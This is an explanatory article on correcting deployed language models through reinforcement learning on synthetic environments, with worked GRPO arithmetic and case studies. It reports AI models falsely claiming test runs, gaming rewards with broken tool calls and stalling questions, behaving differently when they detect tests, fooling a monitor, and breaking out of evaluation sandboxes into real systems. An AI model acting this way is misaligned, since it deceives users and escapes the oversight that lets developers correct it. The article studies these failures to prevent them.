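# Correcting a deployed AI model's behaviour by targeted reinforcement learning on synthetic data

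## The problem and the correction procedure in outline

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Billions of numbers, called the model's weights, determine those probabilities, and training sets the weights. A developer *deploys* a model by making it available to users in a chat service, through a programming interface or inside someone else's product. Faults that nobody saw in the laboratory tend to appear after deployment. The developer can respond by rewriting the instructions that accompany every request, filtering the output, withdrawing the model, or training it further.

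A *correction* is further training of a deployed model aimed at one unwanted behaviour, the *target behaviour*. Targeted reinforcement learning on synthetic data is one way to make a correction. The developer builds artificial cases that resemble the failure, has the model attempt each one many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model no longer fails on cases not used in training, and its other behaviour has not got worse, the corrected version replaces the old one.

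A programmer might ask a coding agent (a language model with access to the programmer's files and command line) to fix a bug. The agent edits a file and reports that all the tests pass, but its command log contains no test run. Even if the tests would have passed, the report is false because it describes an observation the agent never made, and a programmer who relies on it may ship broken code.

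How often this happens depends greatly on the agent. Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *MiRL*, sorted 12,746 wrong steps that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, took across 2,017 command-line tasks, and "Makes false claims about tests" was the most frequent kind. The agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran some test in 99.7% of requests, so they could almost never have claimed a pass without running any test. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran fourteen agent set-ups eighteen times each and counted three reporting faults together: claiming a pass without a test run, never mentioning a destructive command, and editing files while saying almost nothing. Five runs of Google's Gemini CLI and two of Anthropic's Claude Code showed one of these faults, and most set-ups never showed any.

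False reports more broadly are common, though. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Most of these claims were based on real work. In one case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw the test pass in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next try.

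### Why testing before release misses such faults

Developers test their models before release, but in the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why these tests poorly predict how models behave afterwards. The test sets are too narrow to cover everything that people do with a model. The prompts are also unrepresentative of possible inputs, because evaluators pick ones that are hard or likely to cause trouble. Finally, models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic as evaluation-like, compared with almost 100% of the material in traditional tests such as SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks.

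Williams and colleagues propose replaying real conversations with a new model writing the next reply. This would have caught "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1, which used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. Correction after release is still needed because the replays are not reliable enough to replace it. For GPT-5.4, the rate of calculator hacking predicted from replays was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

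Coding agents pose a further problem because benchmark tasks don't include a programmer. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, therefore extracted 16,118 episodes from 20,574 real sessions in which a developer visibly objected to something. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. Between February 2025 and April 2026 the overall rate of episodes fell, but the share involving false reports grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards may favour correct code and responses that sound finished, because honest reporting is harder to measure. This seems plausible, since an agent that fixes a bug but makes up a test run would still get full marks from a test suite that checks only the final code.

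### From a complaint to a new release

A correction begins when a user complains or an automated scan of the traffic flags something. The developer then has to define the fault exactly. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* shows that this is difficult even for something as concrete as running tests. Its rules count a test run when the agent calls a test runner such as pytest, or runs a Python script of assertions that writes no file to the repository. They count a claim of success when one of the last three non-empty messages states success and the final message contains no hedge. An independent rewrite of the same rules lowered the measured share of requests with a test run, a passing last run and a success claim from 61.3% to 56.3%.

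The developer next defines the *scope*, the set of situations in which the target behaviour occurs and the correction should apply. For the coding agent, the scope might be every task that ends in a report about tests. The developer has to decide whether it also includes the plugin case, where a test did run but established less than the agent claimed, because this determines which cases to build. The developer also needs *contrast cases* to mark the limits of the scope. These look like the failure, but the usual behaviour is right and must stay, as when the agent runs the tests, sees them pass and says so. Without contrast cases, training could easily produce an agent that never again says that tests passed, or that apologises at the end of every message.

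The developer then generates the cases. Each case here is a *synthetic environment*, an artificial task setting with instructions, files, tools and perhaps a simulated user, in which the model acts and receives a score. One environment might contain a small repository with a bug and a working test suite. In another, the suite might take twenty minutes to run, or the test runner might be missing, so the honest report is "I could not run the tests".

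The developer trains the model on these cases and then tests it on new ones. The two most important measures are the *failure rate*, the share of in-scope cases in which the target behaviour still appears, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of contrast cases in which the model wrongly applies the correction. The developer also has to check unrelated abilities, since narrow training can make a model lose them. If the results are good, the developer releases the new version and keeps measuring how often the fault occurs in real traffic. A pipeline called A3 automates much of this process.

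### What the training does to the model

The simplest form of further training is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The developer supplies prompts with finished answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. For the coding agent, the answers could be transcripts in which an agent runs the tests and accurately reports the results. Because SFT trains the model to imitate these answers, someone has to produce good ones first.

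*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop, which takes a prompt, samples responses from the model, assigns each a number, and adjusts the weights to favour the responses with higher numbers. The number is the *reward*, and one complete attempt is a *rollout*. Someone has to be able to recognise a good answer without having to write the ideal one.

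Sometimes a program can do that. Parikh's count only required comparing the agent's final message with its command log and fixed lists of phrases. Where wording varies too much for such rules, the developer uses a *judge*, a model that reads a response and scores whether it shows the target behaviour. Judges make mistakes, and their accuracy depends on their instructions. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could find any unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 59.71% of them. A detector they built with the same model, which checks each claim against the records using a list of known patterns, caught 86.98% and raised fewer false alarms. If a judge misses a false report during training, the model being trained is rewarded for it.

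RL can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. Clay and colleagues showed this by training models to produce one particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Rewarding near misses can overcome this problem. The problem hardly arises for the coding agent, since agents already run tests and report the results truthfully much of the time.

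A model trained only to maximise reward can drift into odd behaviour that happens to score well. Many recipes therefore subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the original model. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, estimates the penalty for each token as ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the current one. If the probability hasn't changed, ρ is 1 and the penalty is zero. If training has halved it, ρ is 2 and the penalty is 0.307, which DeepSeek multiplied by 0.04 before subtracting it. Some recipes omit the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does so to encourage exploration in mathematics,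 where the aim is to improve a skill. The case for a penalty is probably stronger in a correction, which aims to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone.

*Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) limit the change in another way, by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A typical 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter adds to it the product of a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. This saves memory, and the developer can detach the adapter if the correction goes wrong. However, training so few numbers can still change the model's behaviour substantially.

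### Group relative policy optimization

A raw reward says little by itself. If an attempt earns 1, is that good for this task, or does every attempt earn 1? *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, answers by comparing attempts at the same task. It samples a group of rollouts, scores each, subtracts the group's mean reward from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

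advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The result is the rollout's *advantage*, which is the same for every token in the rollout. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. In the usual form, which *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) sets out for rewards of 0 and 1, a clipping rule also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by a large amount in one update.

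Suppose the coding agent attempts one synthetic task 16 times, the group size that Tian and colleagues used. In 4 rollouts it runs the tests and reports the result truthfully, for a reward of 1. In the other 12 it claims a pass without running anything and gets 0. The mean reward is 4/16, or 0.25. The honest rollouts are 0.75 above the mean and the others 0.25 below, so the squared deviations sum to 4 × 0.5625 + 12 × 0.0625 = 3. Dividing by 16, as the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Some software divides by 15 and gets 0.447, which changes little. Each honest rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each false report has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The 16 advantages sum to zero, with a strong push towards each honest report and a weaker push away from each false one.

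The advantage a behaviour receives depends on the other rollouts in its group. If 15 of the 16 rollouts are honest, the single false report gets −3.87 and each honest one gets only +0.26. If all 16 are honest, or all 16 false, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* filters out such groups.

This makes rare faults hard to correct. If every prompt carried a 1% risk of a false report, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts would contain one, and at a risk of 0.1% only 1.6% would. Nearly all the computation would go to attempts that teach the model nothing about the fault, so a correction needs cases in which the fault happens often.

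### Why the cases are synthetic

The developer of a deployed model has logs of real use that include its failures, so it is fair to ask why those logs are not enough to correct the model.

Part of the answer is that such behaviours can be rare. Calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, so collecting a thousand examples would require screening about 2.8 million responses. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. When Tang and colleagues searched their sessions for failures, they could count only those a developer had objected to in the conversation, which excluded false claims that nobody noticed.

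A log of a failure also records the wrong answer. Fine-tuning the agent on a transcript that ends in a made-up test result would teach it to make up test results. Someone must supply the right continuation or put the agent back in the same situation to try again, but a transcript does not preserve the situation. Tian and colleagues reran the recorded commands from 640 moments just before an error, each in a fresh copy of its environment, and kept only the 219 where every command returned exactly the recorded output. The log also does not always show what went wrong. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause for nearly half of the inaccurate self-reports.

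Privacy also limits which conversations can be used. For their main experiments, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve models, after removing identifying information. They excluded temporary chats, business customers, API traffic, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These restrictions are sensible, but they rule out most of the settings where an agent would claim to have run a user's tests.

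The strongest reason to use synthetic data is probably that it gives the developer control. In logs, many things vary at once, including the language, the size of the project, the user's patience and whether the tests work. A developer who builds the environment can keep the bug and the instructions fixed and change only whether the test runner starts. If the agent reports honestly when the runner starts and falsely when it doesn't, the broken runner is the likely trigger, and the two versions can be used for training. The developer also decides what the tests would have shown, which makes the reward easier to get right.

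### Training on live users instead

The main alternative to building cases is to let users do the scoring. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes such a system at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is p − 0.25, so the model does best to show nothing whenever p is below 0.25. Every 1.5 to 2 hours, Cursor released a new version to users and gathered the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher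 than before.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated environments reproduce the computer well but not the person using it, and that live training removes this mismatch. They also report that Composer learned to game the live reward. The training pipeline at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer began to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the negative reward. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it scored and collected the data.

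Live feedback looks like an excellent fit for Tab, where the fault is a bad suggestion that the user sees at once. It suits the false test report poorly, because a programmer who believes the report accepts the work, and that acceptance is rewarded. The reward turns negative only if somebody checks. A live user also sees only one answer, whereas GRPO compares sixteen attempts at the same task. Live training exposes real people to each intermediate version, although Cursor runs its own tests before it ships one. Synthetic cases avoid these problems, but they have to imitate reality.

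### Where the idea comes from

The idea of training on failures before they happen is older than coding agents. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described it in several posts in the mid-2010s. "Learning with catastrophes" deals with mistakes so bad that a system must not make them even once, which rules out waiting for a real example to learn from. "Red teams" describes one remedy, in which people or machines look for inputs that would make the system fail badly, so that it can train on them first.

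*Synthesizing training data*, Christiano's post on the website Arbital, turns the search into a game between learning systems. The *actor* does the work, a *synthesizer* makes up inputs for it, and a *distinguisher* tries to tell those inputs from real ones. In the basic version, the synthesizer scores by fooling the distinguisher. Under the heading "Adversarial synthesis", Christiano adds that it can also score by producing an input that might be real and on which the current actor does badly. The input should be one the actor could learn to handle, not just a hard one, and Christiano suggests testing this by checking whether the actor improves quickly when trained on similar examples. He called the synthesizer's task "obviously" very hard, but thought the synthesizer did not need to be much smarter than the actor.

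A correction is easier to start because the developer already has at least one real failure to build from. The developer still has to ask whether a distinguisher could tell the synthetic cases from real ones. OpenAI replayed its own employees' coding sessions with a language model simulating the live tools, then had a discriminator compare the simulated sessions with real ones. At first, the discriminator mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. After OpenAI gave the simulating model the original session, the repository as it was at the time and a database of past tool responses, that rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the discriminator was guessing. Training environments are not always that realistic. Federico Cassano, research lead on Cursor's Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes works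 out that an environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward. An agent like that could learn to run its tests in training but keep skipping them in real use.

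## Deciding that a failure calls for retraining

Retraining takes time to prepare and can go wrong, so before building any training cases, a developer who has seen a failure should find out whether it recurs, how often it happens, how much harm it does, what caused it, and whether a simpler remedy would be enough. The order can vary. If the harm is serious, for example, the developer should contain it before looking for the cause.

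### How failures come to light

User complaints often point to a fault only indirectly. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%.

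Routine measurement can also reveal failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a report on that model's safety tests, describes measuring several kinds of deception, including the calculator hacking seen in GPT-5.1, on representative prompts. The company uses the results mainly to spot regressions, and says a larger deterioration in the most serious categories would lead it to investigate further. These tests only detect faults that somebody has already thought to measure.

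Audits can find failures that nobody has reported. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed. The audit missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then read those. Anthropic found no further cases as severe.

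Noticing a failure also doesn't help much if the people who need to act on it don't hear about it. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board. The break-in at Hugging Face came within a week of the July 5 incident.

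### One event or a pattern

A recorded failure or success is only one sample from a model whose output varies. One of the three Claude models, an internal research model, stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic at first took this as a hopeful sign, but when it later restarted the model from points in the same transcript, the model kept attacking on most attempts. Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck.

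The same check takes little effort for the coding agent that says it ran tests when it didn't. The developer can restore the repository and run the same request fifty times. If the false report never recurs, the cause may be something the developer didn't restore, such as a tool that was down that day, and repairing the tool may be enough. If it does recur, the next step is to try similar situations to see whether the fault extends beyond that task.

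Anthropic did this too, with simulated exercises that had no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious of the incidents, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed environment would give. The results are good evidence that the behaviour recurs, but very weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often a model faces an impossible task there.

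### How often and how badly

Suppose, for illustration, that a fault appears in 1 of every 20,000 sessions and that the service handles 10 million sessions a day. The fault would occur 500 times a day, even though its rate is only 0.005%. A pre-release test of 2,000 sessions would miss it about nine times out of ten.

Rates this low are also hard to measure. If a detector caught all 500 failures but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other sessions, it would raise about 10,500 flags, of which fewer than 5% would be real. Halving the false alarms would cut the flags to about 5,500, and someone tracking the total might wrongly conclude that the model had improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes this problem for conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, which are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the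 reported numbers significantly.

OpenAI acted on these cases anyway, which seems right given what is at stake in each one. On October 3, 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. Five hundred bad replies a day to people in crisis would justify that effort, even though the same number of stray goblins would not.

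Failures can also become more severe without becoming more frequent. When OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents passing each other data, had risen sharply. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company now plans to use severity thresholds to decide whether to contain a problem at once, deal with it during the training run, or wait and deal with it before the next one.

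A failure may also be rare overall but common within the scope. If the test runner is missing in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and the coding agent makes up a result in half of those, the overall rate is again 1 in 20,000. A developer who looks only at the overall rate would miss that the agent fails half the time in a situation the developer can reproduce at will. That situation is useful for correcting the fault, because a correction needs cases in which the fault happens often.

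### What each remedy can do

A developer can respond to a recurring fault in five main ways, which differ in how quickly they take effect, which cases they cover and what else they change.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Everything the update changed | Loses the update's improvements; needs a sound earlier version |
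| Changed system prompt | Hours | Products whose prompt the developer controls | Weak against some faults; may disturb other replies |
| Output filter or monitor | Fast if a simple rule will do | Only what the filter recognises | Stops some legitimate work; adds running costs |
| Removal of a faulty reward or tainted data | Takes effect with the next training run | The cause, in future models | Leaves the released model as it was; may discard good data |
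| Retraining on synthetic cases | Slow, since cases and tests come first | The scope, if the cases represent it well | May damage other behaviours |

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI says that system prompts are easy to modify but affect outputs less than changes in post-training, the stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. However, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same cybersecurity evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production system prompt and surrounding software.

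The two findings are probably compatible. An instruction to stay within stated limits describes acts that a model can avoid, but excessive agreeableness is spread through the tone of many replies, and it's hard to see what instruction would forbid it. The hundredfold drop also followed changes to both the software and the prompt, so the prompt alone may have had a smaller effect.

Filters suit faults that leave a clear trace. For the coding agent, a short program could compare the final message with the command log and block any claim that tests passed when none ran. This would handle the simplest version of the fault without changing the weights, but it would miss the agent that tested its plugin against a stand-in and then promised more than the test had shown.

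Catching faults like that one requires a model as the filter, and such a filter can be misled. Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 incident and found that it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Filters also hinder honest users. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the new checks might stop legitimate tasks, including long-running tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's research and training work takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored.

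Retraining makes most sense when the fault is a general tendency that can't be specified precisely in instructions or filters, such as making up results when a tool fails. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released before GPT-5, sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not. To train GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI built environments in which o3 and similar models had behaved badly, with coding tasks that could not be finished, browsing tools that returned errors, and requests with key information removed. It rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. In OpenAI's tests, deception fell from 47% with o3 to 17% with the new model on coding tasks, and from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools. These are two different models, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the environments. A filter would also still be useful, because a 17% rate of deception is high.

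### The rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

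OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes in the update. Each change had looked beneficial separately, and one was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

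Before release, there was a weak warning sign: some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. However, the standard tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model and later called that the wrong decision. The trial users' approval was poor evidence because people tend to rate a model well when it flatters them.

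Rollback was the right first remedy. The fault had arrived with one update, and the previous version had been out of service for only days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people used the product each week. Retraining first would have left them all with the faulty model while OpenAI built synthetic cases. Rolling back also removed the update's other improvements, such as fresher data, but OpenAI could add them again later.

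The rollback removed the increase in sycophancy, though probably not all of the sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time before April. Retraining came after the emergency and went into the next model, GPT-5, released that August. OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. In early tests on real traffic, it found 69% less sycophancy in responses to free users and 75% less in responses to paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

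### The goblins and the reward behind them

The goblin habit grew because its cause kept operating. At first OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming, which was reasonable, since a rare word is still rare after a 175% rise. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common. A second analysis found that 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions appeared in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of responses. Those responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all others.

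OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. Some of the model's outputs also went into the supervised fine-tuning data for later training, which could reinforce the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

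Even a slight preference in a reward can have a large effect. OpenAI hasn't said which algorithm it used, but group relative policy optimization illustrates this. Suppose that 4 of 16 equally good answers mention a goblin and score 0.6, while the other 12 score 0.5. The mean is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each goblin answer gets an advantage of +1.73. The honest test reports got the same advantage when honest reports scored 1 and false ones scored 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so a preference of 0.1 has the same effect as a preference of 1 if the answers are otherwise equal. In practice, other differences between the answers would weaken the effect of the smaller preference.

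If OpenAI had left this reward in place and built a thousand synthetic cases that penalised goblins, training would have pushed the model in both directions. It might have learned to avoid goblins on prompts that resembled the new cases while still producing them elsewhere. Even if the correction had worked perfectly, the next update could have brought the habit back, and updates are frequent. OpenAI made five major ones to GPT-4o in its first year. Retraining against the symptom is therefore the wrong first step while a faulty reward is still in use, and the complaint that laboratories treat symptoms has some merit.

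An Anthropic experiment gives some support to the worry about partial fixes. Researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and it became misaligned more generally. They then tried to correct it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model then appeared aligned in chat but remained misaligned in programming. This shows that a fault can seem fixed when it has only disappeared from the situations people check. The experiment doesn't test what happens when both rewards operate at once, because the correction came after the cheating and covered too few situations.

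OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. The filtering needed some judgement, as most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. Retiring the personality reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned them even more, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex and published a command that let users remove the instruction. This seems about right for a harmless habit in a model that a successor will soon replace, as correcting GPT-5.5 separately would have taken a lot of work.

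### Training after the 2026 incidents

The Hugging Face incident was far more serious, and an internal research model caused most of it. To find out why, OpenAI reviewed millions of rollouts from past training and evaluation, and found cases in which training had rewarded the kind of behaviour that later did the damage. In one, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that did not allow this, so it took control of parts of the system it should not have touched, and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such probing increased over the course of one of the training runs behind the model.

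This is good evidence that the rewards contributed, though it comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address its cause. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research got six days at OpenAI's offices, but their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents from training (METR and Redwood Research, 2026).

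On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it, rather than trying to correct the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says it slowed down because of the incident and early evidence that Astra might have dangerous cybersecurity abilities. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

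The changes to training itself apply to later models. OpenAI is making more use of graders that score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building environments that train models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original task when they come across exposed passwords or persuasive fellow agents. These environments are synthetic in the same sense as the cases used for corrections, but OpenAI is also trying to repair the rewards as it adds them.

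Anthropic had started repairing its environments before its own incidents came to light. In February 2026 it noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. It discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of them for faults such as exploitable rewards or impossible tasks, and reinstated those only once they were fixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

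After the incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). To investigate the cause, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic found that the same model had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training, which makes it hard to blame the simulations alone.

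In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had been told during the evaluations that it had no internet access when it did. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their targets were real. Fixing the network connection would have prevented these incidents, but it would not have corrected the models' biased reasoning or recklessness.

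Anthropic found no single cause in training for the biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging them. Anthropic did find that training on environments where the task was impossible, and only accepting failure earned a reward, helped. It had built some of these earlier but left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and it now calls leaving them out a mistake. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained from the same halfway checkpoint on a larger set of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, biased reasoning averaged 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the other version. Mythos 5's training also included a new penalty for unnecessary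 questions to the user, so the environments may not explain the whole difference.

Looking for a faulty reward comes before retraining. If the developer finds none, training on well-chosen cases can still help, and waiting for a complete explanation first might take a very long time.

### Conditions for starting a correction

The conditions below combine what the companies report doing with inferences from their cases. Each is marked accordingly.

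1. The failure recurs when the developer reruns the original situation or builds similar ones. (From Anthropic's reruns of its incidents.)
2. A rollback, prompt change or filter is already limiting any serious harm. (From OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o.)
3. The number of failures a day, weighed by the harm each one does, justifies the risk of making the model worse in other ways. (Thresholds based on severity come from OpenAI; weighing them against daily numbers is inferred.)
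4. The developer has searched the rewards, environments and training data for a cause, and has removed or repaired whatever favours the fault. (From the goblin case and Anthropic's April freeze.) If the search finds nothing, the correction can go ahead. (Inferred from Mythos 5.)
5. Cheaper remedies leave too many failures or block too much legitimate work. (Inferred, with some support from OpenAI's comparison of system prompts and post-training.)
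6. The developer can describe the scope and reproduce the failure often within it. (Inferred from how reinforcement learning works.)
7. A test for the fault exists before training begins. (Inferred from the GPT-4o case, in which OpenAI had no such test and added one afterwards.)
8. The model will remain in use long enough to repay the work. Otherwise the new cases belong in its successor's training. (Inferred from GPT-5.5.)

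## Working out what kind of failure it is

One transcript contains many details, and the developer doesn't know at first which matter. Suppose the coding agent was fixing a date-parsing bug, the test suite took twenty minutes, the user had asked it to hurry, and its final message claimed that all the tests passed when it had run none. The agent may make up results whenever a suite is slow, or whenever a user is impatient. It may also do so whenever it can't see a result, even if the cause is a failed deployment unrelated to tests. Each explanation implies a different scope and therefore different training cases.

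Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, distinguish a *failure case*, a single input that the model gets wrong, from a *failure mode*, a recurring pattern of cases that share an error mechanism. Grouping failures by topic would put the false test report alongside other mistakes about dates. Their system therefore has a language model describe each error, combines that description with the text of the problem, and uses the result to group similar failures. From each group it picks about three typical failures and a few at the edge, and pairs each edge case with the most similar case that the tested model got right. A language model then uses this evidence to write a description of the failure mode. The pairs help keep the description from being too broad, because it has to fit the failures but not the similar cases that the tested model got right.

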